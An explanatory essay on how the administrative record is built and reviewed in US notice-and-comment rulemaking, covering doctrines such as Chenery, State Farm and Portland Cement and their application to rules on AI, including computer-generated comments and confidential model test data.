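# Building the administrative record in notice-and-comment rulemaking on AI

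## How a rulemaking record is made

Federal agencies in the United States write most of the detailed rules that people and companies must follow under the statutes Congress passes, such as how much methane an oil well may leak, what a lender must disclose, and when a landlord's use of screening software counts as discrimination. An agency usually makes such a rule by notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Someone who objects to the rule can sue, and the judge decides the case largely on the material the agency had in front of it, which is called the administrative record.

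The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedure for notice-and-comment rulemaking and the grounds on which courts review the resulting rules. Many states have their own procedure acts. AI now affects rulemaking in two ways. Some rules govern software that makes or shapes decisions about people, and software, including language models, can write comments and help agencies read them.

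### From proposal to lawsuit

The core of the procedure takes up about a page. It sits in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making* (2023). (A separate procedure, closer to a trial, applies where another statute calls for a rule "on the record" after a hearing. Agencies seldom use it.)

The agency begins by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the time and place of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the rule's proposed terms or a description of the subjects it will cover. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words on Regulations.gov, the website that hosts most federal rulemakings.

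Suppose the Department of Transportation proposes a braking standard for driverless trucks and bases the maximum stopping distance on a test of forty trucks. Section 553 doesn't expressly require the Department to release the test data, but judges have added that duty. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, cites a 1984 ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of the challenges to national rules. Under that ruling, at least "the most critical factual material" supporting a rule must have become public during the proceeding, since people cannot criticise a test they cannot see. But the duty is in tension with *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that section 553 generally sets the most procedure that courts may demand. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 2008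 that the duty had a shaky legal foundation. Agencies usually publish their studies anyway, since withholding one puts the rule at risk.

Then the public comments. Section 553 gives "interested persons" the chance to send in written data, views or arguments, and leaves it to the agency whether to hold a hearing as well. It sets no minimum period. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, gives thirty days as typical, though big rules often get longer. (The thirty days that do appear in the statute are something else, the wait between publication of a final rule and the day it takes effect.)

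After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with what the statute calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This statement is the preamble, in which the agency explains its reasoning and summarises and answers the comments. For a contested rule, it can run to hundreds of pages. The preamble matters more in court than almost anything else the agency writes.

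Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that an agency must follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as to make it. The Department would therefore have to repeat the process to change or repeal its truck rule. Anyone may petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule.

Commenting on a rule is not enough to entitle someone to challenge it in court. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the main requirements. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the rule caused and that a court could remedy, so a citizen who merely thinks the rule is bad policy cannot sue. The agency's action must be final. The default time limit is six years, but many statutes set a different one. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Corner Post* decision, the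 six years run from the plaintiff's injury rather than the rule's publication, so a business founded long after a rule was issued can still challenge it.

Challengers usually argue that the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that the agency overlooked something relevant or failed to explain its choice reasonably. If the court agrees, it ordinarily cancels the rule (vacatur), but it can also send the rule back for more work and leave it in force in the meantime. Hite (2025) describes both outcomes for environmental cases in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

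### Who comments, and which comments need an answer

Section 553 does not require commenters to have expertise or to be residents or citizens. Companies, trade associations, scientists, states, Tribes, campaign groups and private individuals all comment. Most rulemakings draw few comments. According to counts Corcoran cites from before online filing, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) significant rules of 1989 drew 25 comments on average, and 42 rules from fourteen agencies in 1996 averaged 33. The internet raised the maximum far more than the average. The EPA's Clean Power Plan, a proposal on emissions from power plants, drew over four million comments.

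An agency must respond to significant comments, but not to every comment it receives. The standard definition comes from *Home Box Office v. FCC* (D.C. Cir. 1977): a significant comment raises a point relevant to the decision that, if the agency accepted it, would require a change in the proposal or "cast doubt on the reasonableness of a position taken". The court excluded "purely speculative" comments, which give no factual or policy basis for their claims.

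In the truck example, suppose a mechanic submits a one-page comment saying that all forty test trucks ran on new tyres, attaches the purchase orders, and adds that trucks in service mostly run on worn ones. That comment is significant because, if the mechanic is right, the stopping distance is wrong. Ten thousand postcards opposing driverless trucks express a view that the Department may well want to know about, but it can answer them together in a paragraph. A letter warning, without evidence, that the brakes might fail in some unforeseen way probably needs no answer. Corcoran is right that no bright line separates these cases, and many lawsuits depend on whether a particular comment was significant.

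Commenters like the mechanic do not need to be experts. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argues in *Comment from Senior Fellow Nina A. Mendelson* (2021) that comments from ordinary individuals are relevant and useful in many rulemakings. But the test favours comments that make a checkable point, and these are easier to produce for organisations with money for lawyers and consultants. A trade association that attaches a 200-page engineering study hopes to persuade the agency, but it is also putting evidence where a judge can later see it.

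### The docket and the record

People often use "docket" and "record" interchangeably. In 2013, ACUS found that agencies and courts had become confused about the difference, so it distinguished three collections of documents.

The rulemaking record is everything before the agency: its notices, all submitted comments, transcripts of any oral presentations, advisory committee reports, and any other material the agency considered. The public docket is the version that outsiders can read on Regulations.gov or in a reading room. Once someone sues, the agency gives the court the administrative record for judicial review, with an index and an official's sworn statement that the record is accurate and complete.

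The three mostly overlap. Trade secrets and other confidential business information may belong to the record but never appear in the docket, and the agency can then ask the court to accept them under seal. Drafts and internal advice usually stay out of both because the law protects an agency's deliberations before it decides. Some agencies list what they have withheld in a log, and others do not mention it. In 2013, many had no written policy on this.

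ACUS takes "considered" to mean that someone with real responsibility for the rule looked at a document to judge whether it mattered. This excludes a paper that an official merely flicked past in a filing cabinet but includes a study that the official read and rejected. The agency may not drop such a study from the record because it disagreed with the analysis or does not intend to rely on it.

Under the ACUS definition, every comment submitted during the comment period belongs to the record, whether or not any official considered it. A study on a university's website enters the record only if someone at the agency considers it, but attaching it to a comment puts it in the record as soon as the comment is filed. Commenting is therefore the main way for people outside government to shape the record.

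### Evidence that comes too late

Courts judge the agency on the rulemaking record, not on evidence that either side gathers afterwards. The rule goes back to *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a motorway through a Memphis park, in which the Supreme Court told judges to review the full record that was before the official at the time of the decision.

Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court showed how strictly it meant this. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had twice refused a group's application to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, each time with a short letter. An appeals court thought the letters too thin to review and ordered a trial, where the applicants would have to prove their case anew and opponents of the bank could testify. The Supreme Court threw out that order and held that review should centre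 on "the administrative record already in existence, not some new record" made in court. If the explanation was too brief to assess, the judge could get a fuller one from the agency through affidavits or testimony. If the stated reason then failed on the existing record, the matter went back to the Comptroller.

*Camp* concerned a licence, and the APA's phrase "the whole record" originally referred to formal hearings, but courts apply the same limit to ordinary rules. If a manufacturer loses the truck standard rulemaking, runs a better test with four hundred trucks and brings the results to court, the judge will be unwilling to weigh them. The right course for the manufacturer is to petition the Department to reopen the rule. The Department can't rely on a better test of its own in court either. This limit matters a great deal when the facts change quickly. If an agency issues a rule on AI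 software in March, the court judges it on the information the agency had in March, however much the software has changed by the time the court hears the case.

Courts generally review only the agency's record, and the exceptions are narrow. They presume that the agency compiled its record properly unless a challenger shows otherwise. If the challenger shows that the agency left out something it had considered, the court can order it to complete the record. A harder route is to make what *Overton Park* called a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", which lets the challenger question officials and bring in material from outside the record. Lower courts have not settled whether review is fully limited to the record when the claim is that the agency violated the Constitution.

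The best-known use of the bad-faith exception came in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. The trial judge allowed the challengers to seek evidence beyond the record. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, Chief Justice Roberts thought the judge had done so too early but agreed that the evidence did not match the Secretary's explanation. Gavoor and Platt (2020) recount that documents added to the record by then supplied the strong showing the exception requires, and the Court rejected the decision because its stated reason was a pretext. The National Law Review's *Going Beyond* reports that every federal appeals court recognises the exception, but the overwhelming majority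 of courts have declined to use it.

### Reasons that come too late

Arguments are subject to the same rule as evidence. The principle is named after the leading case, the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, the Chenery group that managed it bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The Commission accepted that they had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It nevertheless ordered them to give up the shares at cost plus four per cent interest, while every other preferred shareholder received stock in the new company. It said that courts had long forbidden people in a position of trust to trade in this way. The Supreme Court reviewed the precedents and found that courts had not. The Commission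 then argued instead that its long experience with reorganisations had taught it that managers hold a strategic position that calls for a strict rule.

The Court would not consider that reason, even if it was a good one, because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

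An appeals court will uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, and judges uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned. Justice Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, justified treating agencies differently on the ground that Congress had entrusted the policy judgement to the Commission. If a court upheld the order on a judgement that the Commission had not made, the court would be making that judgement itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise argues that the doctrine rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

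The principle still decides large cases. In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended DACA on the ground that it was illegal. The programme protected people who had been brought to the country as children from deportation. Nine months later, with lawsuits under way, her successor issued a second memorandum that added new reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court majority refused to consider the new reasons. The department could have explained its original reasons more fully or made a new decision on new grounds, but it had done neither. SCOTUSblog reports that Chief Justice Roberts treated it as a basic rule that an agency must defend its decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time.

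An agency whose reasons are rejected in court can write better ones and reach the same result. The Commission did this when it "recast its rationale", and it won in the Supreme Court's second decision in the case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, in 1947. But a second round takes time, and a new administration may not want the old result. Rule-writers also have good reason to answer awkward comments in the preamble, because lawyers cannot supply missing reasons later.

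### Points nobody raised

A company that sends no comment keeps its right to sue, but it may have little left to argue, partly because of the record rule. If nobody told the Department about the worn tyres, the record contains nothing about them, and a judge can hardly fault the Department for ignoring them.

Many courts go further and refuse to hear an objection that no commenter raised with the agency, unless the agency addressed the issue on its own. Some statutes require this. The Clean Air Act, for instance, generally allows courts to hear only objections that someone raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period. The argument for this rule is that it is fair to give the agency a chance to fix a mistake before a judge considers it.

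Where no statute limits judicial review to objections raised in comments, it is less clear whether a court will refuse to hear new ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that under the APA, courts cannot require a party to exhaust its remedies within the agency before suing unless a statute or agency rule requires it. That holding concerns internal appeals rather than arguments missing from a comment letter, so it does not settle the question, but a party raising a new objection can cite it. *Corner Post* is a further complication because the plaintiff did not yet exist when it would have had to comment. Careful lawyers therefore put every objection they can think of into the comment letter, which is one reason industry comments are so long.

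### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Because anyone can comment, agencies receive three kinds of comment that give them trouble. A mass comment campaign is an organised effort that produces many identical or similar comments. A computer-generated comment has text produced by software, which may be a simple template-filling program or a language model. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of a person who did not write or approve it.

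Public argument tends to run these together as "fake comments", but a comment can be any one of them without being the others:

- A conservation group drafts a letter, and 40,000 members read it, agree with it and send it under their own names. The result is a mass campaign. People wrote the text, and every name is genuine.
- The owner of a small haulage firm asks a language model to turn her notes on the braking standard into a clear letter, checks it and files it once, as herself. The comment is computer-generated and nothing else.
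- A man types a single letter praising the standard and signs it with his neighbour's name. The comment is falsely attributed, though no software wrote it and no campaign lies behind it.

Mass, computer-generated, and malattributed comments can occur together. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 rulemaking on net neutrality raised concerns about all three and did much to establish the idea that they are one problem. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a study that began as a report to ACUS and drew on interviews with agency staff, treats them separately. It concludes that none has been found to violate federal law, that they do not generally undermine rulemaking, and that they do not amount to a crisis. The interviews date from 2020, before language models could write a fluent and distinct letter for every name on a list, so the study's conclusions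 about computer-generated comments are less reassuring now.

Most of this does not affect whether a comment is significant. The haulage owner's point about brakes is as good or bad as it would have been in her own words, and the agency needs to answer a sound point only once, even if it is repeated 40,000 times. False attribution does more damage, particularly when the comment is testimony. If a letter describes what happened to its signatory on an icy road but the signatory never wrote it, the letter is worthless as evidence, and the agency may not find out.

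### Rules that skip the procedure

State agencies follow their own states' procedure acts, which resemble the federal act but have important differences. California's, for example, requires agencies to respond to every objection or recommendation on a proposal, not only the significant ones.

Many federal actions need no comment period. Section 553 does not apply to military and foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency management, grants, benefits and contracts. It also exempts rules of internal procedure, as well as interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which set out an agency's views without binding the public. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Attorney General's manual of 1947 gave the example of an air-safety authority that learns from a crash investigation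 that a rule must change at once. Courts have since read the good cause exception narrowly.

Agencies that invoke good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and takes comments afterwards. By one count that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, agencies never finalised about 60 per cent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s. Courts may also never review such a rule if the agency replaces it before they decide. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to extend deadlines in its methane rules for oil and gas. Environmental groups sued because the agency had not taken comments first. In December the agency replaced the interim rule with a version that responded to comments, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the agency had had good cause.

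Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the second Trump administration has stretched all these exceptions. They cite a finding by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that agencies issued about 31 per cent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 without notice and comment. That percentage proves little on its own, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies published no proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of the rest. The kind of rule that now skips the step is better evidence. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department used the exemption for grants to drop, without comment, its long-standing regulations against practices with a discriminatory effect. Judges have resisted some of this. In 2026 a federal court in Washington vacated parts of an interim rule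 on immigration appeals because they affected people outside the government too much to count as internal procedure. The government has appealed.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, from both section 553 and the APA's provisions on judicial review. The Act goes beyond the foreign affairs exemption, which would cover many of these rules anyway. A chip maker affected by one of them ordinarily cannot challenge it under the APA.

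## How courts judge a rule on its record

*Every Court Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online Forum, cites a study of all the federal rules the government has classed as "major" since 1996. Opponents challenged just over a fifth of them in court, and almost half of the challenges succeeded.

Challengers usually argue that a rule is arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court calls review on this ground narrow, because judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. Three of the Court's decisions show roughly how much an agency must write down to survive this review.

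### The repeal that never mentioned airbags

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) (*State Farm*). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the passenger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department's road-safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags and 40 per cent to have automatic belts.

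By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and drivers would be able to detach most of those belts permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict even a five-point rise in belt use. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, and the agency feared that the public would resent safety rules in general. It rescinded the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

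The carmakers wanted the Court to treat the repeal like a decision not to regulate in the first place, which judges rarely disturb. The Court refused. An agency that rescinds a rule must explain the change, and the test is the same as for a new rule. The Court then listed four grounds on which a rule would normally be arbitrary and capricious. The illustrations here use the driverless-truck braking standard:

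1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The Department might allow a long stopping distance to help a manufacturer in an important state, when the statute tells it to weigh safety and cost.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, such as wet roads.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. The Department might write that a full load makes no difference to braking when its own test found a large one.
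4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise can account for it, for instance a forecast that hauliers will fit new tyres every week.

NHTSA failed on the second ground. In its own 1981 analysis, the agency said that airbags worked. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags, but NHTSA never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. In court, lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court disregarded these reasons because NHTSA had never given them. It added that agencies need not consider every conceivable alternative, but that NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing rule already provided for them.

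The Court divided more closely on the seatbelt question, five to four. In surveys in the record, drivers with automatic belts used them at more than twice the rate of drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars would not start unless the belt was on, and because their buyers were unusual. The Court accepted this as a matter of expert judgement, but found that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Someone who reconnects an automatic belt is protected on every later trip until somebody detaches it, whereas a manual belt must be fastened on each trip. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists already wore belts on some occasions, so the effect might be large.

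NHTSA had also rejected belts that cannot be detached, saying that passengers feared being trapped, although in 1978 it had accepted that such a belt let people out easily. It could change its mind, but it had to explain why. The four dissenters thought its explanation for detachable belts was adequate, though "by no means a model".

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without reinstating the passive-restraint requirement, and the agency remained free to repeal it with better reasons. The requirement returned, and the Justice Department later described a standard that again called for passive restraints in the front seats of new cars. A federal judge relied on the same demand for a reasoned explanation when blocking the 2020 fair-housing rule on predictive models.

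### Thin data that was enough

In *State Farm* the Court also accepted that agencies often have to act on inconclusive data, but it required them to do more than recite the words "substantial uncertainty". *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) best illustrates how little data can be enough.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must review its media ownership rules every four years and repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. In 2017 it relaxed three limits on owning broadcast stations, all decades old (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That FCC Permissibly Relaxed Media Ownership Limits*, 2021). Challengers argued that the FCC had no sound basis for predicting that the change would not harm station ownership by women and minorities.

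The evidence on that question was poor. The record held incomplete data sets and studies from Free Press, an advocacy group. According to Quimbee's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project*, a study aid for law students, the FCC read the studies and the data as showing a long-term rise in minority ownership after earlier relaxations of its ownership rules. The FCC had repeatedly asked for a forecast, but nobody had produced a good one, and commenters submitted little information, according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021). The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the record could not support the FCC's prediction.

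The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the agency had to act within a "zone of reasonableness", but federal law did not require the FCC to run its own studies. The Constitutional Law Reporter adds that the Court gave weight to the FCC's candour about the gaps in the evidence. The Court accepted the Commission's "best estimate, based on the sparse record evidence".

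The FCC won with arguably worse evidence than NHTSA had. It had raised the awkward question, invited evidence, admitted the faults in what it received, and addressed the studies its opponents relied on. NHTSA lost after failing to address the most obvious alternative. *Prometheus* is less help to an agency that never asked for evidence, because the FCC could point to its own unanswered requests.

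### One sentence among 112,000 comments

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court was much less forgiving. Ozone pollution drifts across state lines, and the Clean Air Act forbids a state's industry to contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet air standards. If a state does not submit an adequate plan, the EPA must write one. In 2023 it wrote a single plan for 23 states, called the Good Neighbor Plan. To decide how deep the cuts should go, it plotted the cost of removing each further ton of pollution and looked for the "knee in the curve", the point after which extra spending removes much less pollution.

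Several states had meanwhile challenged the EPA's rejection of their own plans in regional appeals courts. They won temporary orders covering twelve of the 23 states, and the EPA suspended the Good Neighbor Plan there. Ohio, which the plan still covered, argued that the knee might fall somewhere else with a different group of states, and that the EPA had never explained why it would not.

The EPA had written that the plan could continue if a court removed some states, but it had not explained why its cost analysis would still hold. Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, found that commenters had raised this concern and that the EPA had sidestepped it. The Court therefore concluded that the challengers would probably win, and it suspended the plan against them while the case continued.

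Justice Barrett, joined by the three liberal justices, replied that no commenter had raised the point. The closest was the Air Stewardship Coalition, which wrote in one sentence of a forty-page letter that the EPA would need a "new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it treated the states' own plans differently from its proposal. The letter did not mention the knee or the cost threshold, and it was one of more than 112,000 comments. Barrett wrote that the words expressing the concern were "the Court's, not the commenter's". Gorsuch called this hair-splitting and held that the EPA was on notice.

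Barrett also thought the record answered the question. The EPA had built its cost curves from national, industry-wide data, so removing states should not have moved the knee. When the EPA turned down requests to reconsider the plan in March 2024, it likewise said that its method gave the same result for two states or for twenty. But that explanation came a year after the plan, and at oral argument the government's lawyer had been unable to say with certainty that the result would be the same.

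Barrett's reading of the letter is more convincing, and *Every Court Everywhere All at Once* agrees with her. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear an objection that rested on two oblique passages in a forty-page comment, one of 280,189 that the agency received. Delaying the plan also risked considerable harm, since the EPA had estimated that it would prevent up to 1,300 premature deaths in 2026 alone. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, in *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan*, criticises the majority for not weighing the effects on public health.

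The decision's reach is less certain. It was a prediction about who would win, made before full briefing, and an early post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet found no broad implications in it. The *Yale Law Journal* essay takes it more seriously, advising agencies to assume that the risk of losing part of a rule in court is always an important aspect of the problem, and to respond whenever a comment even arguably mentions it. The agency can explain why the remaining parts would work on their own, concede that they would not, write an automatic adjustment into the rule, or give reasons for leaving the question until a court raises it.

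### Comments the EPA did not answer

Section 553 requires an agency to consider comments but not to answer them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges came to require answers anyway. For decades they treated a reply as part of a reasonable explanation. Then in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court described it in passing as a procedural duty under the APA, without saying where in the Act it came from. Levin, a law professor, thinks the result is sound because a written answer is good evidence that someone considered the comment. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that such duties have grown far beyond the Act's text, drain agencies' resources and favour business interests that can afford to use them.

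Both views seem partly right, judging by the most instructive recent case, *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). It was decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and concerned a correction factor in the EPA's test of cars' fuel economy. The EPA was switching to a test fuel containing 10 per cent ethanol, which holds less energy than the old fuel, and the law requires results comparable with those of 1975. A factor of 1.0 means that a car's fuel economy falls by the same percentage as the energy in its fuel. The EPA chose 0.81. If the true figure is closer to 1.0, the test understates fuel economy, carmakers have to build more efficient cars to meet the same standard, and people buy less petrol. Corn growers and fuel sellers sued.

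The EPA had tested eleven cars and used the results from ten. The factor for individual cars ranged from 0.44 to 1.05, and one commenter calculated that the 95 per cent confidence interval for all cars ran from 0.42 to 1.20. Commenters also cited the EPA's 1995 guidance that such a test needed at least 75 to 100 vehicles. The cars dated from the 2013 to 2016 model years, and three of the four General Motors engines among them were already out of production. The EPA had kept a Chevrolet Malibu with an accelerator fault, which gave the lowest reading, and dropped an Acura that gave the highest. Reversing those two choices would have raised the factor to 0.90. The EPA had asked how it might use carmakers' own test data, and a trade association sent figures for 95 newer vehicles that indicated a factor close to 1.0.

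The EPA replied to all these comments in two paragraphs, and in court it acknowledged that it "did not fully respond to specific comments". The judges found it enough that the comments, if true, would have required a different number, without deciding that the commenters were right.

The court accepted one part of the two paragraphs. Commenters had cited published studies with higher factors, and the EPA answered that those studies tried to isolate the effect of energy content, while its own factor also accounted for other differences between the two fuels. The court found this reasonable and upheld the EPA's choice. This direct answer, only a couple of sentences long, helped the EPA more than its assurance that it had designed the study carefully.

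The court then cancelled the 0.81 factor. It leaves a faulty rule in place only when there is a serious possibility that the agency can justify its choice and cancelling the rule would be disruptive. The EPA had already decided to test more and newer cars, which the judges took as a tacit admission of error. Other courts are more willing to leave a faulty rule in place. In *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent a rule on a flame retardant back to the EPA for fresh rulemaking but kept the rule in force.

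In another ruling, in August, the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected the argument that the EPA should have barred a class of long-lasting toxic chemicals from certain exemptions altogether instead of judging them case by case. The court did so because the EPA had expressly considered both approaches and explained that some uses, such as closed systems for making semiconductors, might deserve an exemption.

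### Data the public never saw

Commenters could challenge the eleven-car test in detail only because the EPA had published its data. The duty to publish such data is known as the *Portland Cement* doctrine, after a 1973 decision of the D.C. Circuit on emission limits for new cement plants. The EPA had based the limits partly on plant tests whose results and methods it did not release in time for manufacturers to criticise them. The court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a "critical degree, is known only to the agency".

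Critics object that judges, not Congress, created this disclosure duty. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine "cannot be squared with the text" of section 553. Levin reports the usual defence, which is that disclosure gives meaning to the section's requirement that agencies consider comments.

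Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court. Justice Thomas has similar sympathies. The Federalist Society notes that he wrote separately in *Prometheus* to object to procedural requirements the lower court had made up. Levin doubts that Kavanaugh could persuade his colleagues on the related duty to answer comments, because four other conservative justices relied on that duty without reservation in a 2022 dissent. For now, lower courts enforce both duties.

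In the radio case, the FCC wrote rules for sending broadband over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would drown out their signals. The agency relied on its own field tests, but the D.C. Circuit recounts that it released five of the studies only after issuing the rule, with passages blacked out. The court required the FCC to disclose the missing passages for comment. According to ARRL, the amateurs' association that won the case, one study had concluded that emissions from a line showed virtually no decay 230 metres from the device that feeds in the signal. The association could have used that finding in its comments had it seen it in time.

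A court can still vacate an entire rule because the agency never took comments on a study it relied on. The full Fifth Circuit did this in *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026), where the Department had used such a study to justify the costs of a 2024 rule requiring airlines to disclose extra fees. A three-judge panel had earlier sent the rule back without vacating it, as Public Citizen's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Challenge to DOT Airline Consumer Rules Ends With A Fizzle* describes. By the time the full court ruled, a new administration ran the Department and conceded the error, which makes the case weaker authority for contested disputes. The concession also let the administration get rid of an inherited rule faster than by repeal, which would have required its own notice and comment.

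Opponents of an EPA rule on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, cited the airline decision within weeks. Fox Rothschild's *Parties Trade Post-Argument Letters Over EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation* (2026) reports their argument that the EPA should have published its cost figures with the proposal.

This duty is harder to meet for rules on AI because companies hold much of the best evidence. Developers know how their models performed in safety tests, how much computing went into training them and what went wrong after release, and they treat much of this as trade secrets. Suppose an agency sets a safety limit using test results that three developers shared in confidence. If it publishes the results, it may break trade secret law, and developers will probably stop sharing them. If it withholds them, a fourth developer can argue, as the radio amateurs did, that it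 had no chance to criticise the evidence that mattered. The agency could file the results under seal so that the judge can read them, but people who wanted to comment still couldn't see them.

When test results are confidential, the agency can partly compensate by publishing totals and a full account of the method, or by repeating the tests on models that anyone can download, though either may support the limit less well than the confidential results did. Developers also control what reaches the agency, so a company can attach a flattering study to its comment and withhold an embarrassing one.

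An agency with no confidential data may be in a stronger legal position. As the FCC did in *Prometheus*, it can use the proposal to ask developers for figures, report how little it received and make its best estimate. A developer that ignored the request will find it harder to argue that the agency had too little evidence.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

The day after *Ohio*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984) in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

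The Clean Air Act, for example, does not say what it means to "contribute significantly" to a neighbour's pollution. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the cost-based approach in the EPA's Good Neighbor rules as a reasonable way to fill the gap. A court deciding the question for the first time today would have to determine the best reading itself. *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), on the repeal of net neutrality, also dates from the *Chevron* period.

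*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review facts and policy. If a statute leaves a choice to the agency, the court decides the limits of that choice and then applies *State Farm* to what the agency did within them. For example, the court decides whether a chatbot is a "high-risk system" under a statute, because that is a question of meaning that no number of comments can settle. If the agency makes a finding about how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the court reviews that finding on the record.

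Agencies have begun to use the *Loper* decision to repeal rules. In April 2025 President Trump relied on it in a memorandum on repealing unlawful regulations. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper's Impact on Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) quotes two law professors, Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, who took the memorandum as a sign of how unpredictable the law had become. A proposal to rescind the definition of "harm" to endangered species also relies on the decision, on the ground that the definition does not match the statute's "single, best reading". Critics quoted in the foundation's *Loper, Stare Decisis, & the Endangered Species Act* (2025) point out that the Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995.

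An agency that repeals a rule because it says the statute leaves it no choice can treat most evidence about the repeal's effects as irrelevant. But if a court reads the statute differently, it cannot uphold the repeal on policy grounds, because *Chenery* bars the agency's lawyers from supplying reasons the agency did not give at the time.

### An incident-reporting rule

A hypothetical rule shows how these doctrines apply together. Congress tells an agency to make developers of "advanced" AI models report serious incidents promptly, and to consider the cost. The agency proposes that anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report such incidents within 72 hours. It reasons that the largest models pose the greatest danger, and it estimates that the rule would cost the whole industry $3 million a year. The agency receives three sets of comments.

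The first is 50,000 identical emails asking for a tougher rule because AI is moving too fast. The agency must consider them, but it can answer them all in a sentence or two. If it forgot to answer them, a court would almost certainly do nothing, because the emails contain no fact or argument that could require a change. Cultural Heritage Partners' *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that form comments sent en masse generally do not matter in later litigation. The risk for the agency is missing an email that differs from the rest. For example, a hospital engineer might add two paragraphs about a model failure that took nine days to diagnose. That would be a significant comment on the 72-hour deadline, and agencies use sorting software partly to find such comments among the copies.

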